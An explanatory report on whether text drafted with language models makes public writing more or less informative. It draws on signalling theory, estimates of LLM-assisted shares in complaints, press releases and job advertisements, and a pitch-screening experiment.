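# Does writing with language models make public text more or less informative?

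## What informational value means and how cheap writing could change it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in response to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People now use LLMs to draft many kinds of text for strangers, including job advertisements, cover letters, press releases, complaints to regulators and scientific papers. The writer may supply every fact and have the model only reword them, or type one line and have the model fill in the rest. The term "LLM-assisted text" covers both cases, as long as the model wrote or substantially rewrote the words.

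Economists have studied since the 1970s how strangers convince each other of things they can't easily prove. Their work supports two opposite predictions about whether readers learn more or less from text written with language models. One is that readers will learn less, because they used to draw conclusions from the effort good writing required, and they lose the grounds for those conclusions when writing well takes little effort. The other is that readers will learn more, because many people had something worth telling but couldn't put it well, and now they can.

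### What a reader can learn from a text

The informational value of a text is how much it improves a reader's beliefs or decisions about what the reader wants to know. It therefore depends on the reader and their question. A cover letter can be true and well written but have no informational value for an employer who would have interviewed the same people, with the same confidence, without it.

Similarly, in decision analysis, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning how some uncertainty turns out before having to choose. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, connect better beliefs to better decisions. They accept a measure of information as valid only if it matches what the news would be worth in some decision problem. They then prove that, when the measures of information and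 uncertainty come from the same problem, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. So a researcher can study beliefs alone and still learn something about decisions. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, study beliefs this way in hiring and investment. They take the squared distance between a candidate's true expertise and what the evaluator believes about it, and average it over candidates. A smaller average means higher screening accuracy.

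Public text can inform a reader through its content, as a signal about its writer, and in aggregate. Suppose a customer writes to a regulator that her bank charged the same $35 fee twice on 3 March. The content is the stated facts, which an official can check against the account. A signal is a feature of the text that readers take as a sign of something about the writer. Here, the regulator may infer from the effort that seems to have gone into the letter that the customer is serious, though nothing in it proves this. The letters also have aggregate value: if 400 arrive in a month that usually brings 50, the count is evidence of a fault at the bank that no single letter could establish. A language model could easily make each letter's content clearer while making the signal uninformative and leaving the regulator unsure what the count means.

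### Spence's argument

The standard account of signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so it has to judge by visible traits. Some, such as age, are outside the applicant's control. Others, such as education, the applicant can acquire at a cost in money, time or psychological strain, and Spence calls only these "signals". His central claim is that a signal can separate good applicants from bad only if it costs the good ones less. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same wage offers will all make the same choice, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

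An invented example shows the mechanism with letters in place of degrees. A firm receives applications from equal numbers of able and weak people. A good letter takes an able applicant one hour to write and a weak applicant three. Both would spend up to two hours to get an interview, and the firm interviews people who send a good letter. So only the able applicants write one, and the firm can sort everyone correctly.

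This gain can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. The firm started with even odds on each applicant and ended up certain, so the presence or absence of a letter carried one bit.

Now a language model cuts the time needed to write a good letter to six minutes for both able and weak applicants. Everyone gains by writing, so everyone writes, and a firm that receives a good letter is back to even odds that the applicant is able. The letter's information has fallen from one bit to zero. A firm with twenty applicants and ten interview slots used to fill all ten with able people, but now it gets five on average. The firm has to choose interviewees at random, but weak applicants still write. An interview is worth two hours of their time, so spending six minutes on a letter makes sense as long as their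 chance of getting one is better than one in twenty.

Economists call this pooling, when different kinds of sender send the same signal and readers cannot tell them apart. Spence had already described a version in which everyone acquires the same education although it "conveys no useful information", because anyone who skipped it would receive a lower wage. Similarly, an applicant who stops writing letters looks worse than the rest, so applicants keep writing them after the letters have stopped helping anyone choose.

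Spence also explains how readers adjust. Employers hire, watch how the new people perform, and revise what they believe about the signal. A firm that still trusts good letters once applicants can write them with a language model will hire some weak applicants, notice, and trust letters less. Until readers adjust, they presumably put too much faith in good prose, so a study run during that period would measure something different from one run later.

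The drop to zero depends on the model making the letter take able and weak applicants the same time. Suppose instead that it cuts the able applicant's time from one hour to two minutes and the weak applicant's from three hours to six minutes. Everyone still writes the old letter, but the firm can restore the original separation by requiring thirty times the work, so that the able again spend one hour and the weak three. (Anything between twenty and sixty times would do.) When both take six minutes, requiring more work doesn't help, because any requirement that deters the weak also deters the able.

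*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applications in which a letter's informational value depends on how hard it is for a weaker applicant to imitate a stronger one. Easier imitation can raise the standard that strong applicants must meet to stand out, rather than making them indistinguishable from weaker ones. They remain indistinguishable when the burden of standing out exceeds the benefit of being recognized. Employers can also turn to evidence that AI replaces less easily, such as a supervised work trial. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, there is always an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability. The most able workers buy nothing and, unless AI output is very cheap, work harder than they did before.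 If workers can also sell output, and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they worked.

Letters may become worthless to readers if everyone writes one, but that is only one of several possible outcomes. Readers may instead learn as much as before, while good applicants have to do more to show their quality. Both papers show that this can be bad for applicants, but readers lose no information.

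### The argument that value falls

The pessimistic argument has four premises, and someone can accept one of them without the others.

The premise about effort comes from Spence's mechanism. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, name job applications and college essays as cases where readers traditionally relied on writing as a costly signal of quality. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to personal messages, where words may be credible because of the emotional or reputational burden on the writer as well as the time spent. But the premise holds only if writers' effort used to vary with the qualities readers cared about. If long, careful letters came mostly from applicants with free evenings, employers lose little when they can no longer identify those applicants.

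Another premise is that texts become more alike. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026) imagines an economic historian with a document that the usual explanation doesn't fit. She asks a language model for a draft before putting the problem into her own words, and the model will usually return a clear version of the usual explanation. She can edit the draft, but it is no longer built around the document that doesn't fit. This kind of homogenisation, in which texts by different writers become less different, damages their content as well as their value as signals. Shared phrasing alone does much less harm. Two letters in the same bland tone still give the reader different information if only one mentions six years spent repairing pumps.

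A greater volume of text could also make readers stop reading. Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, starts from the fact that reading takes effort and that readers can't know what a message is worth before reading it. With nothing else to go on, they will read only if the average message is worth the effort. In an invented example, reading a message takes five minutes, a useful message is worth twenty minutes, and a useless one is worth nothing. If 30 messages in 100 are useful, the average is worth six minutes and the reader reads them all. If easier writing adds 100 useless messages, the average falls to three minutes and the reader stops, so the 30 useful messages go unread. A modest fall in average quality could therefore cause a sudden loss. This example extends Gans's model, which holds the share of useful messages fixed when volume increases, and it doesn't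 apply to readers who can sort messages quickly.

A greater volume of writing also changes what readers can infer from the number of messages. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, explains that a political leader can rationally take a cue from the size of a protest movement because people's willingness to bear the burden of taking part carries information. The count is still imperfect, since some extremists take part to sway the leader regardless of what they privately know. If a complaint that once took an hour to write takes six minutes, the regulator's 400 letters may include many trivial grievances, or many letters from one determined person.

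The last premise is that writing with language models introduces invented details. Cowgill and colleagues describe a 2023 federal lawsuit in which a lawyer used ChatGPT on a brief; the judge found fake quotations in it and imposed sanctions. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate a different harm from the loss of a signal. Readers who know that a precise date or quotation may be invented have to discount or check the true ones as well, even when the writer intends no deception.

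### The argument that value rises

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, set a "clarity view" of good writing against the "signaling view". On the clarity view, an employer prefers a well-written résumé because it is easier to see from it what the applicant can do. The prose itself is no evidence of ability.

Their model changes one assumption of Spence's. Writing a good résumé is still harder for some people than for others, but the difficulty is unrelated to how productive they are. Only productive applicants have something good to report, so an unproductive applicant gains nothing by putting effort into a résumé.

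In another invented example, a firm receives résumés from ten able and ten weak applicants. Five of the able applicants write well enough to make their records clear, so the firm recognises them. The other fifteen résumés are unclear, and one in three of them belongs to an able person. On average, a résumé carries about 0.31 bits of information about whether the applicant is able. If a writing tool then lets all ten able applicants describe their records clearly, only the weak applicants' résumés remain unclear, and the information rises to one bit. Writing also becomes easier in the letter example, but with the opposite result. The weak applicants are worse off here because the firm no longer confuses them with able people who write badly.

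People working in a second language are the most obvious people to benefit. Gans expects generative AI to help people with poor skills in the reader's language write messages that are easier to understand. Fourie argues, in nearly the same terms as the clarity model, that the difficulty researchers have writing in English is unrelated to the quality of their evidence. Complaint counts may also become more informative when more people can write complaints. If an hour of difficult writing kept some wronged customers from complaining, the old total reflected writing ability as well as harm, and a larger total may be a better guide to harm.

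Easier writing could also bring fuller detail, if writers spend the time they save on adding particulars. But readers may not believe particulars that take no effort to write. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk requiring no effort or expense generally works and the view that it is never credible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, uses game theory to explain that such talk carries no information when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, but can carry some when the interests of sender and reader partly align. An employer who needs people for night shifts gains by saying so in the advertisement, because applicants who can't work nights are of no use. An applicant who wants the job regardless has no such reason to be candid, so the employer has to rely on claims that can be checked.

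Optimists also argue that losing polish as a signal could be a gain, because polish may never have tracked merit. An employer who mistook fluency for competence would make fewer errors if every letter were equally fluent and only the facts differed. This works if everyone uses the tools about equally well. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game a signal. As the signal becomes easier to manipulate, observers learn more about people's skill at gaming it and less about their natural behaviour. If some applicants are much better than others at getting a persuasive letter out of a language model, differences in that skill may replace differences in polish without telling employers any more about merit.

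The clarity model's most vulnerable assumption is that weak applicants can never produce a good résumé. That was reasonable for the tool van Inwegen and colleagues considered, which corrected spelling and grammar and suggested changes of style. It is less reasonable for a program that will write fluently about experience the applicant never had. Van Inwegen and colleagues expect better writing technology to "ruin" writing as a signal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a language model helps people report facts they know or imitate people who know those facts. It plainly can do both, so theory alone can't settle whether it makes writing more or less informative. In the model of Cowgill and colleagues, the answer depends on how the help is spread between experts and non-experts.

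### What would count as evidence

Some of the easiest outcomes to measure don't help decide between the two arguments. Under either one, readers would rate LLM-assisted text as better written, and people who use the tools could get more interviews. The difference is whether they get those interviews because employers understand them better, as in the clarity view, or because employers draw mistaken conclusions about them, as in the signalling view.

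The most direct test is to take applicants whose expertise researchers already know and have readers judge it from letters written with and without a model. If readers judge less accurately from the letters written with a model, that supports the pessimists, and if they judge more accurately, it supports the optimists. When nobody knows the applicants' expertise in advance, researchers can use later performance instead. If the quality of letters written with a model is a weaker predictor of the quality of later work, that would suggest the letters have become less informative.

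Van Inwegen and colleagues propose a related test, which is whether employers are later disappointed by the people they hire. Disappointment would be good evidence that the writing misled them, but its absence is weaker evidence than it looks that the writing is still informative. A firm that knows everyone uses a language model will ignore the letters, expect average applicants and get them. It won't be disappointed, but it will know less about applicants than it used to. A shift towards interviews, references or work trials would help to reveal such a case, but it wouldn't by itself show that the firm is worse informed overall, because the new evidence may leave it better informed even as the letters lose their value.

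More checkable facts per text, with no rise in the share that are false, would favour the view that language models make public text more informative. Smoother texts with fewer specifics, or with more invented ones, would favour the opposite view. For complaints, it is useful to compare the number received with the harm that investigators then find. The number should track harm more closely than before if language models mainly help people who once found writing a complaint too much effort, and less closely if they mainly add trivial or duplicate complaints.

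The effect of language models also depends on who has them. An experiment that gives one to a few applicants while readers still expect unaided prose measures the advantage of adopting it early. Spence's argument is about what readers can infer once everyone has a model and readers know it. One effect can be positive while the other is negative.

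## How much public text is drafted with language models, and how the share is estimated

In 2023 and 2024, people still wrote most public text without a language model. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that models had written or substantially rewritten about 18% of the text in complaints to a US financial regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and 3 to 4% in job advertisements. The paper came out in the journal *Patterns* in October 2025, but its data on job advertisements end in October 2023 and the rest end by September 2024. Later evidence, mostly from other kinds of text, suggests that use has kept growing.

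### Estimating a share without judging single texts

One way to estimate the share is to count how many texts a detector flags, but detectors can make more mistakes with some writers than with others. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports a test of seven widely used detectors from the early days of ChatGPT. They wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. A count based on those detectors would have depended partly on how many of the writers were non-native speakers.

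The alternative is to estimate a share for a whole collection of texts, or corpus, without deciding about any one of them. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, using peer reviews for AI conferences. At one conference, the word "meticulous" became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence after ChatGPT's release, and "commendable" about ten times as likely. Some human reviewers write "meticulous" themselves, so the word proves little about any one review, but a jump of that size across 28,000 reviews is much harder to explain without ChatGPT.

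The rise in a word's frequency can be used to estimate the share of model text in a corpus. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts, 21% of model texts, and 5% of texts in the corpus. If the share of model text is α, the word should appear in (1 − α) × 1% + α × 21% of the corpus. Setting this equal to 5% gives α = 20%, because the corpus rate is 4 points above the human rate and the model rate is 20 points above it.

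The real estimator combines many words. Let P(x) be the probability of a sentence x in human writing and Q(x) its probability in model writing. If a share α of the sentences comes from a model, the corpus is a mixture in which x has probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). For n sentences, the log-likelihood is

log L(α) = Σᵢ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)], with i running from 1 to n.

The estimate is the α that makes this sum largest, which is the share that best fits the words in the corpus.

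To calculate P(x), the researchers use word counts from human sentences to estimate the probability p that each word appears in a sentence. They then multiply together p for every word in x and 1 − p for every vocabulary word not in x. They calculate Q(x) the same way from model sentences. This method ignores word order and treats words as if they occurred independently, which they don't. The peer-review study used only adjectives, while the later study of public text used every word.

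With one word, maximizing the likelihood gives the same answer as the simple calculation. If 50 of 1,000 texts contain the word, the log-likelihood is 50 log(0.01 + 0.20α) + 950 log(0.99 − 0.20α), which peaks at α = 0.20. At that share, a text that contains the word has an 84% chance of coming from a model, and a text without it has a 17% chance. Nearly four in five model texts don't contain the word, so searching for it would miss most of them. The estimated share includes them because the calculation accounts for how often models leave the word out.

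### Where the comparison text comes from

For human writing, Liang and colleagues used texts from 2021, or from 2019 for the UN, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To approximate the prose people were getting from ChatGPT, they had a model reduce each real text to bullet points and then expand the points into full prose. The human and model texts therefore cover the same subjects, so differences in their word frequencies should reflect how the model writes rather than what the texts are about. The procedure also resembles a common way of using these tools, such as typing a few facts and asking for a letter.

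Liang and colleagues ran two checks on peer reviews to see what kind of help from ChatGPT the method detects. The estimate hardly rose when ChatGPT had only corrected typos and grammar, but it came close to the true share when ChatGPT had expanded an outline into a full review. Both results fit the definition of LLM-assisted text used here.

For complaints, press releases and job advertisements, the researchers also mixed human texts from 2022 with model texts in known proportions between 0 and 25%. Their estimates came within 3.3 percentage points of the true shares. This shows that the method can recover a share when the comparison text is right, but not that the comparison text resembled what complainants and press officers were getting from their own prompts.

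The choice of prompts and models is probably a larger source of error than the 3.3 points. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes to it the difference between two groups' results. Using estimators of this kind, the groups got 35% and 18% for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. Liang's group got the lower figure, so its estimates for public text could also be low.

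### The estimates for four kinds of public text

The complaints went to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards them to the banks and lenders concerned. The job advertisements come from LinkedIn. Newswire and PR Newswire distribute companies' press releases.

| Kind of text | Texts collected | Data end | Estimated share in the latest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 687,241 | August 2024 | 17.7% |
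| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | September 2024 | 23.8% on Newswire, 16.5% on PR Newswire |
| Job advertisements | 304.3 million | October 2023 | 3–4% overall, 5–10% at firms posting at most two a year |
| UN press releases | 15,919 | September 2024 | 13.7% |

Liang and colleagues drew random samples of up to 2,000 texts a month from these collections, or 2,000 a quarter for the UN, so they didn't analyse all 304 million advertisements.

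The percentages are shares of sentences, not of documents. If 100 complaints have ten sentences each, an estimated share of 18% could mean that a model wrote 18 whole complaints, or three sentences in each of 60. The estimate would be the same in both cases, though they would be quite different for an official reading the complaints.

The method also produces false positives. For texts from before ChatGPT, it estimated that the model-written share was 1.5% for complaints, 2 to 3% for press releases and up to 2% for job advertisements at small firms. Errors of this size matter little to an estimate of 18%, but they could make up a good part of the 3 to 4% for all job advertisements. Liang and colleagues did find that the figure was generally higher than before ChatGPT, by more than chance would explain.

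Small firms used models much more in their job advertisements than large firms did, particularly if they were young. Among firms that posted at most two vacancies a year, the share of LLM-assisted text was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. In some roles, the young firms' share was between 10 and 15%. Liang and colleagues suggest that large firms used models less because they have more staff to write advertisements and often repost old ones. But the small firms placed only 1.4 million of the 304 million advertisements, less than 0.5%, so someone browsing LinkedIn in late 2023 would have seen a far smaller share of LLM-assisted text than the small firms' advertisements contained.

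The use of language models to write complaints varied by area. By the third quarter of 2024, the estimated share of complaints drafted with them was 19.9% in areas with fewer university graduates than their state's median and 17.4% in areas with more. The gap was wider within highly urban areas, where the shares were 21.4% and 17.8% respectively. The share levelled off at 18.2% in highly urban areas as a whole and at 10.9% in other areas.

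Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, found that model use in the same complaints grew first in areas where more residents speak a language other than English at home, and had evened out across areas by 2024. Both findings would be expected if models appeal most to people who find official English difficult, as the optimistic argument assumes. But they are weak evidence for that assumption, because they describe neighbourhoods rather than the individuals who used models. In a less educated area, the people who complain with a model's help may be the better-educated residents.

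Some differences between states are too large to explain this way. The share in early to mid-2024 was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia, while California and New York were both near 17%. Liang and colleagues suggest that small samples may be part of the reason. Copying could also contribute, because if many people file the same complaint from one template, a single person's decision to draft that template with a model could change the figure for a small state.

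### Did adoption level off?

Liang and colleagues describe a rapid rise in language model use in 2023, followed by a plateau. The plateau is clearest in press releases on Newswire, where the share was 24.3% in December 2023 and 23.8% the next September. For complaints, the share rose from 15.3% in August 2023 to 17.7% a year later. The plateau is weak for the UN, whose share rose by about a third, from 10.1% to 13.7%, over about the same period. The job data end three months after their peak, which is too soon to show whether adoption had settled.

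One explanation the researchers offer is that the people most willing to use a model had all started by late 2023, while older organisations, regulated industries and writers worried about errors held back. They acknowledge that newer models may instead be harder to detect, or that people may have become better at editing the output, and they suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound.

The invented word from earlier shows how a false plateau could arise. Suppose the true share of model text doubles from 20% to 40%, while newer models use the word in 11% of their texts instead of 21%. The word now appears in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5% of the corpus, the same as before. Anyone who still assumes a rate of 21% will estimate the share at 20% in both years.

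Counting the words that language models overuse seems to have missed recent growth in AI writing on the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 490,000 English-language pages from 2021 to 2026 through a detector trained to recognise AI writing. On .com sites, the share of pages it flagged rose from 3.8% in early 2024 to 9.4% in early 2026. They also counted words that models are known to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Those words were hardly more common in early 2026 than two years before, at about 26 per 10,000 words, though em dashes, which models also favour, had doubled. Liang and colleagues use every word rather than a short list, so the problem may affect their estimates less.

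In a Pew Research Center study, a detector of language-model text flagged 10% of all pages in July 2026 and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry such a date, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, far below the later figures. A stronger commercial detector showed the same upward trend.

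Press releases by members of the US Congress provide similar evidence. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the frequency of em dashes without spaces around them was roughly steady from 2021 to 2024, then more than doubled in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% to 24.8%. The result is only exploratory because the study failed one of the checks set in advance, but em dashes became more common across the web at about the same time. If heavy use of the dash is a habit of models from 2025, its steady frequency before then is little evidence of whether congressional staff were already using older models.

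*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a strong rise in LLM-generated text in the British and Swedish parliaments, concentrated in the last one or two years. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of a model's help by December 2025, with no levelling off. The 89% isn't directly comparable with the 18% of complaint text, since a paper counts if a model helped with any part of it.

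Their method doesn't require knowing how often current models use a word. They set that rate to 100%, the highest possible value, which gives a minimum for the share of model text. With the invented word, the minimum is (5 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 4%. One word gives a weak bound, but counting texts that contain any of a large set of words can bring it much closer to the true share. If newer models drop the words, the estimate can miss growth in model use, but the change won't appear as growth. The method depends on a guess about how people would be writing today without models, which Holzwarth and colleagues extrapolate from 2018 to 2022. If people have picked up the words that models overuse through reading, the estimate could therefore be too high.

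There is some evidence for a real plateau as well. The marketing firm Graphite studied about 55,000 web pages and found that AI was writing about 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release, with no growth since early 2025. The figures come from a promotional announcement by Copyleaks, which supplied the detector, and it could have the same trouble with newer models. Still, most people who wanted to use a model to write articles for search traffic may well have started early.

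### What is known since 2024

None of this later evidence directly updates the original four series. For job advertisements, the estimates from October 2023 appear to be the latest of their kind. For corporate press releases, PR Newswire's survey *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) gives a figure far above the 16.5% that Liang and colleagues estimated for releases on PR Newswire a year earlier. Both figures could be right, because someone who asks a model for a headline or an opening paragraph counts as a user in the survey but adds only a sentence or two of model-written text.

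A second estimate for complaints, by Shin and colleagues, is 9.8% in March 2024. This is much lower than Liang and colleagues' estimate for about the same time, but it measures something different. Shin and colleagues scored each complaint separately and counted only those that scored at least 99%, so a complaint that a model had partly rewritten could easily fall short. Their series was also highest in its final month, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plateau.

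Neither estimate can safely be applied to complaints today. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) reports 6.6 million complaints for 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, and 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit reporting. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), a fraud commentator's analysis, found that 59.3% of the complaint narratives published for 2025 matched another one word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. With so much copying, the share of complaint text that a model wrote could be very different from the share of complainants who used one. Outsiders may not be able to check, because the bureau has said it will stop publishing the narratives.

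### Why a share is not a measure of informational value

The estimator uses word frequencies, which don't show whether a statement is true or new to the reader. For example, all of the comparison text counts as LLM-assisted, although it should contain roughly the same facts as the real complaints and press releases whose bullet points a model used to write it. A complaint full of dates and sums that a model made up would also count as LLM-assisted.

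A rising share does not by itself show that text is getting worse. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. In their abstract, reprinted on the blog New Savanna (2026), they report evidence that the growth of AI text made sites more alike in meaning. They found no statistically significant evidence that it made sites less accurate, though the study could have missed such an effect.

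The share of text written with models also doesn't show which writers use them, and the same share can leave readers better or worse informed. Suppose a firm receives letters from 50 able and 50 weak applicants. Without models, 30 of the able applicants write good letters and everyone else writes poor ones. Now 20 applicants use a model to produce good letters, so 20% of the letters are LLM-assisted. If they are the 20 able applicants who write poorly, the firm can identify all 50 able applicants by their good letters. If they are 20 of the weak applicants, only 30 of the 50 good letters come from able applicants, and the firm is worse informed than before.

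## Pitches written with and without ChatGPT: a screening experiment and its model

How much the firm in the last example learned depended on which applicants used a language model. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, published in *Management Science*, Cowgill and colleagues turn that idea into a general model and test it. They had people pitch for a job or an investment with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors which writers had real experience in the field. ChatGPT made these judgements 4 to 9% less accurate on average, but more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries. Both findings are less certain than they sound, for reasons that also matter for the rest of the evidence on job applications.

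### The model

A sender writes a pitch and a reader judges the sender's expertise from it. The quality of the pitch is a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is how much AI improves a given sender's pitch, and it is zero when AI is unavailable. The reader sees only the total, but knows whether AI is available and how much each part tends to vary between senders.

In the model, everyone gains the same amount from an extra hour's work, so everyone puts in the same effort. A reader who understands this can subtract the effect of effort when judging a pitch. Pitches are informative because experts write better ones with the same effort.

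The key quantity is the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It is positive if AI improves experts' pitches more than other people's, negative if it improves them less, and zero if the boost is unrelated to expertise.

Cowgill and colleagues prove that the reader's average squared error is

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise,

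where ρ is the correlation between the quality of a pitch and the sender's expertise. If ρ is zero, the pitch is no help and the error is the whole variance of expertise. If ρ is one, the pitch reveals expertise exactly. Writing V for a variance and C for the covariance, the squared correlation when AI is available is

ρ² = (V_expertise + C)² / [V_expertise × (V_expertise + V_boost + V_noise + 2C)].

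In the paper's example, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, the quality of pitches has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Half of that comes from expertise, so ρ² is 1/2 and the error is 0.50. If AI gives people boosts unrelated to their expertise, the variance of quality rises to 4, only a quarter of it comes from expertise, and the error rises to 0.75. But if the covariance between boost and expertise is 1, ρ² is 2²/6, or 2/3, and the error falls to 0.33.

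| | Covariance of boost and expertise | Reader's average error | Variance of pitch quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| With AI | −1.25 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| With AI | −1 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| With AI | 0 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| With AI | 0.62 | 0.50 | 5.2 |
| With AI | 1 | 0.33 | 6.0 |

When the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI is one, each extra unit of expertise brings, on average, one extra unit of boost, so an expert's average lead over a novice doubles. But people with the same expertise also get different boosts, because some are better at prompting or get luckier outputs, and this adds noise for the reader. AI makes pitches more informative only if the wider lead outweighs the added noise.

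In the illustrative case, the two balance at a covariance of about 0.62. Below that, readers can be worse off even though AI helps experts more than it helps anyone else. At a covariance of 0.5, for example, the error is 0.55, higher than without AI. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if AI helps people with something to report much more than it helps others.

At a covariance of −1, experts' smaller boost cancels out their greater expertise, so experts and novices write equally good pitches on average and the reader learns nothing. If the covariance were lower, novices would write better pitches than experts, and a reader could treat a poor pitch as a sign of expertise. Cowgill and colleagues show that AI can help readers this way, but they think it unlikely. With the variances in the example, AI can't help readers this way, because the covariance would have to be below −1.62 and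 it can't go below −1.41.

The model also covers homogenisation of quality, though not of wording. AI makes pitches more alike in quality only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost, which is −1 in the example. This means AI has to help weaker senders a good deal more than stronger ones. When boosts are unrelated to expertise, the variance of quality doubles and readers still learn less, so more variety between texts doesn't prove that readers can tell the writers apart.

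Less effort also doesn't prove that readers learn less. Senders work harder when readers respond more strongly to a better pitch. With a covariance of one, AI widens the range of pitch quality, so readers respond less to each point of quality than they did without AI. Senders therefore put in a third less effort, but readers still end up better informed.

Cowgill and colleagues cite a demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram as a case where the covariance might be large and positive. Abram, who has no art training, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them blind. Both improved with DALL·E, but the artist, who could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history, made pictures that were rated much higher. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but the same thing could plausibly happen with a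 technical report.

### The experiments

Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiments in spring and summer 2023 with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 343 senders had experience in one of two fields but not the other. The fields were data science and management consulting in the hiring experiment, and retail and education in the start-up experiment. Each sender wrote a pair of pitches in each field, one pair as an expert and the other as a non-expert.

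Senders first wrote a pitch of 500 to 1,500 characters in each field without AI. Cowgill and colleagues then encouraged them to improve both pitches with ChatGPT, either by pasting in the first version or by asking for a new one and editing it. For the unfamiliar field, the researchers told senders to make their experience sound as relevant as possible.

The 801 evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the field they judged. Each read eight pitches, except for four who read sixteen, for a total of 6,440 evaluations. They rated each pitch's quality from 1 to 5 and chose a range, such as 60 to 80%, for the probability that the sender had worked in the field. They also said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a background check on the applicant or for market research on the business idea. They knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT, and that experts and non-experts were equally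 likely to have used it.

### How much accuracy the evaluators lost

The 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, calculated as p(1 − p), where p is the probability they gave that the sender was an expert. Uncertainty is highest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as the evaluator becomes sure either way. The 9% is a rise in the squared difference between p and the truth, which counts as 1 for an expert and 0 for a non-expert. Both percentages are approximate because they are differences between average logarithms.

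The table gives the main results from Cowgill and colleagues before they adjust for differences between individual senders and evaluators. Each true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of its estimate.

| Measure | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' uncertainty, in logarithms | −1.86 | −1.82 | +0.043 | 0.012 |
| Squared error, in logarithms | −1.99 | −1.90 | +0.092 | 0.039 |
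| Squared error | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.003 | 0.0067 |
| Rating of the pitch, 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 2.91 | +0.084 | 0.034 |
| Variance of ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 | −0.14 | 0.041 |
| Willingness to pay for a check | $37.27 | $39.37 | +$2.10 | $0.73 |

The plain squared error, which is the model's definition of inaccuracy, rose by only about 1%. Given the standard error, this result is consistent with anything from a 3% fall to a 5% rise.

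Taking the logarithm of the squared error changes the result because it gives far more weight to differences between small errors. An evaluator who gives an expert a 90% chance has a squared error of 0.01, and one who gives 70% has an error of 0.09. On a logarithmic scale, that increase counts as much as one from 0.09 to 0.81, the error from giving the expert a 10% chance. With ChatGPT, the share of judgements that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. The logarithmic measure mostly reflects the first drop, whereas in the plain average the second nearly offsets it.

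The estimate of the rise in uncertainty is much more precise, but the rise isn't clearly a loss of accuracy. In the model, more uncertainty means less accuracy because readers are wrong exactly as often as they expect to be. The real evaluators were badly overconfident. Their stated probabilities implied an average squared error of about 0.17, but the actual error was about 0.30. Answering 50% for every pitch would have given an error of 0.25. The evaluators did worse than that with or without ChatGPT, so some extra doubt may well be an improvement for them.

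A simpler test compares the average probabilities that evaluators gave experts and non-experts. The paper's counts imply averages of 47% for experts and 42% for non-experts when the senders had written unaided, and 47% and 44% when they had used ChatGPT. The gap shrank from 4.9 percentage points to 3.0, a large relative fall in the direction the pessimistic argument predicts. But by a rough calculation, the standard error of the 1.9-point change is about 1.4 points, so the change could be due to chance.

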